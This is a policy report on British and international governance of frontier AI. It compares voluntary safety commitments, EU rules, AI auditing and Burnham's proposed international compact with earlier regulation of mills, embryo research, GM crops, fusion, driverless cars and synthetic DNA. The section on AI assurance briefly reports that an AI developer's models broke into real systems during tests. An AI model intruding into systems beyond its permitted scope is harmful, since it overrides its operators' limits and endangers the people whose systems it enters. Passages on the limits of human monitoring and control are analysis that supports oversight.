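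Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 had published a policy, according to the evaluator METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The eight that had not included the Chinese developer Zhipu, which later released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. A voluntary scheme can therefore miss developers whose models cannot be recalled once released.

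Publishing a policy is also the easiest part of the promise to keep. In late 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the 12 policies against 65 criteria from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible for them. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Companies had mostly failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or to say which model capabilities would make them pause development.

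A company could keep its Seoul promise and still score badly, because SaferAI wants stricter rules and chose demanding criteria. The missing pause thresholds are more damaging than the scores, since stopping was the companies' most important promise.

Earlier promises had a similar record. Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined public evidence on whether 16 companies had kept commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The companies averaged just over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent. The average for protecting models from theft was 17 per cent. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so a developer that kept its security measures secret, perhaps for good reason, would have scored nothing for them.

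Disputes have also arisen over individual companies. xAI published a draft policy in February 2025, missed its own deadline for the final version and released it that August. The same month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without full safety information. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

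The promises were still worth having. Hardly any company had such a policy before 2023, and the published ones gave outsiders something to criticise. California then made publication compulsory, which was easier because most of the large developers had already done it. But a company can rewrite a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its policy that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is an understandable response to competition, but the public most needs the requirements to hold when competitors release such systems.

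### The EU code of practice

A company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can rely on it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. A company that refuses, as Meta did, has to demonstrate compliance some other way and can expect more questions. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches those duties up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

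The code is also more precise than the Seoul promises. A developer covered by its safety chapter must report a serious cyber security breach within five days of learning about it, and serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days. The developer must also give the Commission a report on each of its most powerful models. Independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 people and organisations took part.

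The EU's rules share a weakness with the Seoul commitments, because each company still proposes how much risk is acceptable. But under the EU's rules, the company must justify its proposal to an authority that can reject it. The European Commission's power to fine is so new that nobody can yet tell how strict the Commission will be.

Britain could use the same arrangement without adopting the same rules. Parliament would pass a short law requiring developers to manage serious risks, and following a recognised standard would count as evidence that they had done so. A common standard would also save work for companies regulated by several governments. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the American think tank IAPS, offers a single report format that would satisfy the EU code and the laws of California and New York.

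### The business of AI assurance

A standard is more useful if someone outside the company checks compliance. AI assurance is the testing, auditing and certification that give outsiders grounds to trust what a developer claims. In 2024 the government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain, only 84 of them specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri estimate the industry at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year.

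In September 2025 the government published a plan for the AI assurance industry, the Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap. It identified problems with quality, skills, innovation and assurers' access to information, and included an £11 million fund for new techniques. It estimated that, with the right support, the British industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it could reach that size by 2030, while some other accounts say 2035. The industry was worth £1 billion in 2024, so it would have to grow by about 65 per cent a year to meet the earlier date, or about 31 per cent a year to meet the later one.

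In 2024 the government had forecast that the industry would be worth only £6.5 billion by 2035. A forecast that roughly triples within a year is a poor basis for policy, though the industry may well grow quickly. Its growth depends largely on what governments decide, because companies buy more audits when a law or a customer requires them. Projections for the world market run as high as $276 billion by 2030, and a British industry of £20 billion would be roughly a tenth of that.

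Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, so Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for testers and that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) approve the firms that meet them. UKAS already checks laboratories and inspectors in other fields, such as those that test building materials. Approved firms would find it easier to win public contracts, and buyers could avoid the worst auditors.

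Accreditation works when people agree on what a good test is. Auditors use an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to check that an organisation has sound general procedures for managing AI. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and the next year its models broke into real systems during tests. The certificate may still have been correct, since good procedures reduce mistakes without eliminating them, but it did not show that the company's tests were safe. There is no equivalent standard for finding dangerous abilities in a frontier model, so UKAS would have little to accredit testers against.

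Developers usually choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. To avoid this, a regulator could choose the auditor and bill the developer.

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the research organisation GovAI, the chief executives of some developers have committed to hosting outside assessors who would have much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees. GovAI recommends that assessors work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to raise an alarm. Without those conditions, a company could claim to have kept its promise after hosting an assessor for a fortnight and showing them only what it chose.

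### The Manchester Compact and the Dumfries House Principles

Burnham's four guardrails would apply similar ideas internationally. Some are much closer to becoming standards than others.

| Guardrail | Existing guidance | What makes it hard to standardise |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI goes wrong and intervene | Monitoring and shutdown practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Monitoring techniques are new and may stop working |
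| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | Reporting template from IAPS | Governments must agree what counts as an incident |
| Independent experts check developers | Proposals from GovAI | Assessors need secret information |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the wrong hands | Safeguards described by the Frontier Model Forum | "Good" is a political judgement, and open-weight models cannot be recalled |

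Reporting looks the easiest to standardise. Keeping AI under human control is the most important and probably the hardest, because a standard can only describe a method that exists. AISI wrote in a letter to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently behaves as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). A standard could require developers to look for misbehaviour and limit the damage, but not to rule it out.

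The timetable is short. ABC News reported that the Prime Minister's Office wants AISI's proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and that Burnham hopes leaders will sign the Manchester Compact in November 2027. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding on members, so the compact may be only a set of government promises, like those companies made at Seoul.

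The US government is the largest obstacle. On 14 September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) shows that he was answering American technology executives who wanted more government oversight, although some reports present his remark as a rejection of international guardrails. Burnham did not set out his plan at the United Nations until eight days later. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) notes that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

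The White House's plans for the G20 are better evidence of how it would respond to the compact. *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that the White House would press members not to create new oversight bodies. A shared technical standard needs no new body, so it may be the easiest part of Burnham's plan for Washington to accept. Trump has also accepted some voluntary checks. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that on 29 September he and the leaders of AI companies signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews, and that he promised the same day that the government would not limit AI's development.

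In the technology deal of September 2025, Britain and the United States agreed to develop AI standards together. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, reports that the agreement has only partly revived because the two governments still disagree about Britain's digital tax and online safety rules. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, mentions other difficulties, including China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and disagreements within Britain.

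On 4 December the King published ten Dumfries House Principles, which came out of the September gathering in Scotland. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported that they call for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions, for AI to be safe, honest and transparent by design, and for people to share its benefits and burdens fairly. Another principle is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped develop the principles.

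The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the principles' aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". The foundation, which organises private discussions on international affairs, ran the confidential talks that produced the text. The principles may help people from rival companies and governments keep talking, but no auditor could fail a developer for breaching them. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them and said engineers now had to put them into practice, including by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

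### British influence and the developers' influence

Supporters of this approach think standards let a middle-sized country have more influence than its market would give it. A government does not need hundreds of millions of consumers to write a good first draft, and other countries may adopt the draft because it saves them work. Britain's AI cyber code and the spread of Inspect, AISI's testing software, are examples. AISI also belongs to a network of ten public institutes from Europe, Asia, Africa, Australia and North America. In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance on evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an honest broker because it has technical talent and comes from neither of the two AI superpowers. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham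 seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham made a similar pitch for Britain in September.

The objection to voluntary standards is that developers will write most of them. They know their systems best and can afford to send engineers to years of meetings, while a patients' charity or a small university department usually cannot. Regulatory capture could therefore happen before any regulation exists. The company that contributes the most text may also know which requirements its competitors would struggle to meet.

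A company that had adopted the best practice on each criterion from the 12 policies SaferAI scored would still have scored only 52 per cent. A standard that collected what the leading companies already do would clearly improve on any one company's policy, but it would leave out nearly half of what SaferAI thinks a safe industry needs.

The objection is more a reason to change how people write standards than to abandon them. AISI could publish who proposed each requirement and pay for independent experts to attend. It could also write the first draft itself, so that companies would have to argue in public for weakening it. Britain can also influence a standard's text without influencing what companies do. No good public count exists of how many developers follow the European standard that grew out of the British cyber code, and AISI could begin by finding out. Its proposals for the G20 will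 be easier to judge. Few companies have said which capabilities would lead them to stop developing a model. Sixteen promised in Seoul to do so, and a standard that left this out would require less than they promised.

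## What Britain's record with earlier technologies shows

Britain has had to choose between voluntary practice and law with earlier technologies. Parliament sent inspectors into textile mills decades after the first mills opened. It required licences for embryo research after scientists had regulated themselves for several years, and passed a law on driverless cars before any had carried a paying passenger in Britain.

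### The factory inspectorate

Richard Arkwright opened a water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771. Parliament first limited the working hours of mill apprentices in 1802, and those of other children in cotton mills in 1819, but left enforcement to local magistrates. This made compliance effectively voluntary, according to Wikiwand's *Factory inspector*.

The Factory Act of 1833 covered most textile mills. It banned work by children under nine, except in silk mills, and limited those aged nine to 13 to 48 hours a week and those aged 13 to 18 to 12 hours a day. UK Parliament attributes the Act's importance to its four inspectors, who answered to the Home Office. Narayan used them as an example of state expertise, but they also had the authority of magistrates, could enter any working mill and could make regulations without asking Parliament. Few people today would want the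 same official to make rules, investigate breaches and convict offenders.

Four inspectors could not watch the whole industry. If there were 3,000 mills and each inspector visited one every working day, they would reach each mill about once every two and a half years. Their assistants, called superintendents, had no right to enter a mill.

The inspectors also struggled to tell who was under age, because England had no national register of births until 1837. The UK Parliament's *1833 Factories Act* required a surgeon to certify each child's "Strength and Appearance", and parents who needed the wages had a strong incentive to overstate their children's ages. Parliament had chosen a sensible threshold, but officials could not yet measure who met it. Defining a dangerous AI model by what it can do presents the same problem.

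In 1844 Parliament took away the inspectors' powers to make rules and try cases, but made it easier for them to investigate. Their assistants gained a right of entry, and employers had to report accidents. Under UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1844*, anyone who knowingly delayed an inspector or hid a child from one was guilty of obstruction. The law then spread slowly to other industries. According to the Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Labour (H.M. Factory Inspectorate)*, it reached almost all manufacturing in 1878, 45 years after the first inspectors started work.

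The number of young children in textile mills fell sharply in the first few years after the Factory Act of 1833. Economists disagree about how much of the fall the Act caused. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Factory Acts*, Clark Nardinelli thought the limit on hours and the cost of compulsory schooling worked like a tax on child labour, but that better machinery and rising incomes were already reducing it.

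According to The Peel Web, a history site, mill owners who gave evidence to the royal commission that preceded the Act suggested having inspectors. The economist Howard Marvel later argued that the Act favoured large steam-powered mills over water-powered ones, which needed long shifts to make up for days when the river was low. If Marvel is right, the Act, now a standard example of the state protecting the weak, was partly a case of regulatory capture, though it may still have been a good law.

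### Embryo research and mitochondrial donation

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in July 1978. Four years later the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. In July 1984 the committee recommended a statutory body to license fertility treatment and embryo research, and a limit of 14 days after fertilisation on keeping embryos alive in a laboratory. Around that time the first trace of a nervous system is about to form and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee knew that people would dispute any limit, but thought the public needed a definite one.

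Parliament nearly banned the research instead. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban it, and the bill failed only because its opponents used up the time available. That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. It visited clinics, approved research and published guidelines, but it had no power to close a clinic that ignored them.

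MPs voted again in April 1990, this time to allow embryo research, by 364 to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) started licensing in August 1991. It inspects clinics and laboratories and can refuse, suspend or withdraw their licences. Keeping an embryo beyond 14 days is a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years. The Act also bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the authority, so that the profession cannot run its own regulator.

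Mitochondrial donation tested whether this system could handle something new. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a little DNA of their own that children inherit from their mothers. Faults in it can cause incurable disease. In the Newcastle technique, embryologists move the parents' genetic material from a fertilised egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The 1990 Act, as amended in 2008, prohibited this but let ministers permit it through regulations. The HFEA convened scientists several times to review the evidence and consulted the public before Parliament approved the regulations in February 2015. The HFEA gave Newcastle the first clinic licence in 2017 and still decides each patient's case individually.

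In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight babies, born to seven women. None showed signs of mitochondrial disease, according to Newcastle Hospitals. The researchers found slight mutations in three of the babies, but one of the scientists told RTÉ that these were far below the level that causes disease. The oldest child was just over two, so nobody knows the long-term effects. The Center for Genetics and Society's *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* criticised how little information the public had received before then. The complaint is reasonable because the programme depended on public consent, though with so few families, details could have identified them.

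### Whether licensing made the research possible

People usually conclude from this history that early, expert regulation lets controversial science go ahead. Thompson argues in *Mitochondrial donation*, an article for the research charity Wellcome, that breakthroughs are possible "when policy keeps pace with science". Wellcome helped fund the Newcastle research, so it is not neutral, but many British scientists say the same.

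The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act came 12 years after the first IVF birth, so calling it early is generous. For the last five of those years, clinics followed a voluntary scheme. Anyone who wants to build expertise before legislating could cite this as a success. But Warnock had recommended a statute from the start, and scientists nearly lost the right to do embryo research at all because of the delay.

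Passing a law early did not ensure that embryo research could proceed. Germany also legislated in 1990, but its law banned research that destroys embryos. A licensing system was not strictly necessary either. The United States had none, and its federal government would not pay for embryo research, but scientists in Wisconsin used private money to isolate human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Since December 2015, however, Congress has stopped the drugs regulator from considering applications to try mitochondrial donation, and an American doctor who used a related technique in 2016 did so in Mexico.

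A rival explanation is that embryo research was easy to regulate. The field was small, with about a hundred clinics and far fewer research projects, and its laboratories and patients were in Britain. It also moved slowly. Until 2016, no scientist could keep an embryo alive for close to 14 days, so Parliament's 14-day limit restricted almost no research for a quarter of a century. Now that it does restrict research, the HFEA has proposed extending it to 28 days.

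The two explanations are compatible. The small, slow field explains why licensing worked, but not why MPs who had backed a ban in 1985 rejected one in 1990, when the field was larger. The promise of a strict regulator probably helped persuade them, but so did a campaign by scientists and patients, and the first pregnancies from embryos that doctors had screened for inherited disease, which were announced days before the vote. Licensing probably made research politically possible in Britain, but it is much less certain that it would have done so if laboratories abroad had been moving ten times faster.

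### Genetically modified and precision-bred crops

Britain had rules for genetically modified (GM) crops before anyone sold GM food. The Environmental Protection Act 1990 required consent to release a modified organism, and the expert Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment examined each application. In February 1996 two supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée and sold well.

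Trust then collapsed for reasons that mostly had little to do with the crops. In March 1996 ministers admitted that BSE, a cattle disease, had probably killed people, after years of official assurances that British beef was safe. Later that year American soya arrived with GM and ordinary beans mixed, so shoppers could not choose between them. By 1999 supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products. The expert committee was as competent as before, but it could tell people only whether a crop was safe. Many also wanted to know who benefited from it and whether they could avoid it.

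The government responded by seeking more expert evidence. It agreed a pause with the industry and paid for trials on farms across Britain, with results published in 2003. GM beet and spring oilseed rape left less food for wildlife than the ordinary crops, because farmers could spray them with stronger weedkillers. GM maize left more than ordinary maize. Ministers approved one variety of maize in March 2004, but its owner, Bayer, abandoned it within weeks, saying the conditions attached to the approval made it uneconomic. Farmers have never grown a GM crop commercially in Britain, though they feed their animals on imported GM soya.

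Expert approval clearly failed to create trust in GM crops, although their opponents would call the outcome a success, and the trials did find environmental harm. This failure weakens the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's argument that regulating AI will persuade people to use it. The comparison has limits, because shoppers gained little from GM food beyond cheaper tinned purée, whereas millions of people already find AI useful.

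The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 was a second attempt, for England only. It covers organisms that scientists have gene-edited to make changes that traditional breeding could also have produced. Since November 2025, developers of precision-bred plants have used a simpler system, in which they notify the environment department and get the Food Standards Agency's permission to sell food made from the plants. Public registers list the plants, but packets need no special label. That saves producers money, but the lack of labels was one of the things shoppers resented about imported soya. Britain's plans for a food trade agreement with the EU, which has its own rules on gene editing, have made the system's future less certain.

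### Fusion energy

A fusion power station would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Nobody has built one, though scientists ran a large experimental machine, JET, at Culham in Oxfordshire from 1983 to 2023. Ministers had to decide whether a future plant should need a nuclear site licence, as power stations that split uranium do.

Ministers decided that fusion plants should not be licensed like fission plants, and Parliament confirmed this in the Energy Act 2023. The Health and Safety Executive and the environmental regulators will oversee fusion plants, as they did the JET fusion experiment. Ministers judged fusion to be much less dangerous than fission because a fusion reaction cannot run away and stops by itself when something goes wrong, though a plant would still contain radioactive tritium and produce some radioactive waste. American regulators made a similar choice the same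 year.

The fusion policy is the best British example of deliberate restraint. Investors learned early which rules would apply, and two experienced regulators kept their full powers. But officials could estimate the worst plausible accident from the physics and from four decades of running JET, and nobody can make a comparable estimate for frontier AI. It is also too early to judge the policy, since the government's prototype plant in Nottinghamshire is not due until about 2040.

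### Self-driving vehicles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed more than three years of work by the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform. It makes a company legally responsible for how its vehicle drives itself and provides for inspectors who investigate accidents without assigning blame. Ministers published draft principles for judging safety in June 2026, which require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Much of the Act still needs detailed regulations.

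Ministers opened a pilot scheme, similar to the financial sandbox, before finishing them. Jones Day's *Driverless vehicles on British roads* (2026) describes the approvals a driverless taxi needs:

- approval and registration of the vehicle
- a special order exempting it from rules written for ordinary vehicles
- a place on the official list of vehicles that can drive themselves
- a permit to carry passengers

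The permit scheme has operated since 15 May 2026. In London, the government issues the permit but needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority.

On 3 September Uber and the British company Wayve began selling rides in self-driving cars in London without using this scheme. TfL licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a trained driver must sit at the wheel and remain legally responsible. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that TfL approved up to 15 cars for a year. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported the next day that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit. An Uber executive told the Associated Press that it was unclear how long approval would take.

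The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) found that TfL had still not said when it would publish guidance on giving consent. The committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's roads, and wanted TfL to have the power to issue permits itself.

Supporters of restraint can point out that Waymo, an American company, already provides more than 500,000 driverless rides a week in the United States, a figure it gave in the UK government's *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus style self-driving vehicles*. Britain passed its self-driving law early but still has no such service. However, no European city had a driverless taxi service by October, so the law has not obviously put London behind. Companies also had to adapt their software to London, so it is hard to tell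 how much of the delay paperwork caused.

### Synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA by post. It is useful for making medicines and vaccines, but someone could also try to use it to recreate a dangerous virus. Suppliers began checking orders before governments told them to. In 2009 leading companies founded a consortium and agreed a common screening method, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

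Britain published its own guidance 15 years later, in DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). It recommends, but does not require, that suppliers verify who their customers are, compare orders with the DNA of known pathogens and toxins, and report suspicious orders to the police. A customer who keeps DNA from certain listed pathogens without telling the Home Office can go to prison for up to five years, but the company that sold it has no specific legal duty to check the order. The law therefore regulates synthetic DNA at the point of use, which is also where the government prefers to regulate most AI.

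The UK government chose a voluntary approach to screening because ministers thought wider access to synthetic DNA might cause a "small increase" in risk. In February 2026, Vallance (2026), in *Genetics*, told Parliament that the technology department was still monitoring how many suppliers followed the guidance. But by July the government was warning, in its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), that technology was developing faster than policy could adapt, leaving gaps in regulation. In August, ministers were considering a law to make screening compulsory because they feared that AI could help people design dangerous sequences, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). They have not announced a bill.

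The United States acted first, with a policy of 5 November 2026 that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers that screen their customers and orders. The government will phase this in over 340 days. Summarising a report in *Science*, 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes biosecurity experts who welcomed the policy but found gaps. The policy covers new DNA-making machines but not those already in laboratories, and the standards agency that must enforce it is not guaranteed enough money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend the rules to privately funded work.

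Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep American customers. A British supplier might then start screening to comply with those rules before British law requires it, but this would make the British public safer only if the supplier screened its British orders too.

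### Comparing the cases

| Technology | First use | First specific rules | Who is in charge, with what powers | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile mills | 1771 | 1802; inspectors in 1833 | Inspectors with a right of entry | Law spread to most industry by 1878 |
| IVF and embryo research | 1978 | Voluntary in 1985; Act in 1990 | HFEA, which licenses and inspects | Research continued; eight births by mitochondrial donation |
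| GM crops | Food on sale in 1996 | 1990 | Ministers, on expert advice, give or refuse consent | No commercial growing |
| Precision-bred plants | Gene editing in plants from 2013 | Act in 2023, in use from 2025 | Environment department and Food Standards Agency | Too early to judge |
| Fusion power | None yet | 2023 | Existing safety and environmental regulators | No power station |
| Self-driving taxis | 2026, with a driver | Acts in 2018 and 2024 | Government permits, with TfL's consent in London | No driverless service in London by October 2026 |
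| Synthetic DNA | Commercial orders from about 2000 | Voluntary guidance in 2024 | No regulator for screening | Ministers considering a law |

The table offers little evidence that earlier rules are always better or always worse. Parliament acted before commercial use for GM crops, fusion and driverless taxis. The public rejected GM crops, and the other two have no result yet. The longest delay was in the mills, where children suffered for 62 years before the first inspectors arrived. The seven cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of timing, and people tend to remember the HFEA because it worked.

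The evidence on powers is more consistent. The factory inspectorate and the HFEA, the two bodies with the longest successful records, could both enter premises and act on what they found. In both cases, compliance was voluntary before the law was passed. The mills' record was poor in that period. Embryologists behaved fairly well, but they had a strong reason to, because MPs had just shown that they were willing to ban the work. AI companies have faced no comparable threat from Parliament.

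Expertise and a power to refuse consent were not enough to make people want GM crops. People accepted IVF partly because they could see the babies and knew couples who wanted one. A regulator's approval may reassure people who already want a technology, but it is unlikely to persuade those who don't.

### Where frontier AI differs

The most obvious difference between embryology and AI is speed. Seven years passed between the Warnock report and the opening of the HFEA. If the length of cyber task that AI can complete doubled every eight months, as AISI estimated in 2025, it would grow more than a thousandfold in seven years. Parliament could write a 14-day limit into law because researchers could not yet keep embryos alive in the lab for anywhere near that long. The computing thresholds in AI laws, by contrast, went out of date quickly. The HFEA's experience therefore supports giving a regulator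 flexible powers more than writing a number into an Act.

Foreign ownership limits British officials' control less than it first appears. They have most control when the dangerous activity happens in Britain. Waymo is American, but to carry passengers across London it has to put cars on the city's streets, where officials can inspect or remove them. A frontier AI developer can train, test and run a model without bringing anything to Britain. DNA suppliers are in between, because a foreign company can supply a British laboratory by post, but the parcel has to cross the border.

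Copying is a bigger obstacle, because anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, whereas very few people have the skill and equipment to use the published method for mitochondrial donation. Narayan said in October that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island". GM crops are the closest precedent, because seeds reproduce and pollen spreads to other fields. The 1990 rules therefore required consent before release, when refusal could still prevent the spread. The same logic applies to publishing a model's weights.

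The other technologies also had a fairly definite purpose. The HFEA licenses a named research project, and a self-driving car can be compared with a careful driver. There is no such comparison for an AI model that both writes software and advises patients. Steam power is a better parallel because it also had many uses. Parliament regulated the mills, railways and ships that used steam engines, but never licensed the engines in general. But boilers kept exploding in all of those places, and the Boiler Explosions Act 1882 required owners to report an explosion to the government within 24 hours so that officials could find the cause. Factory owners were not required to have their boilers examined regularly until 1901.
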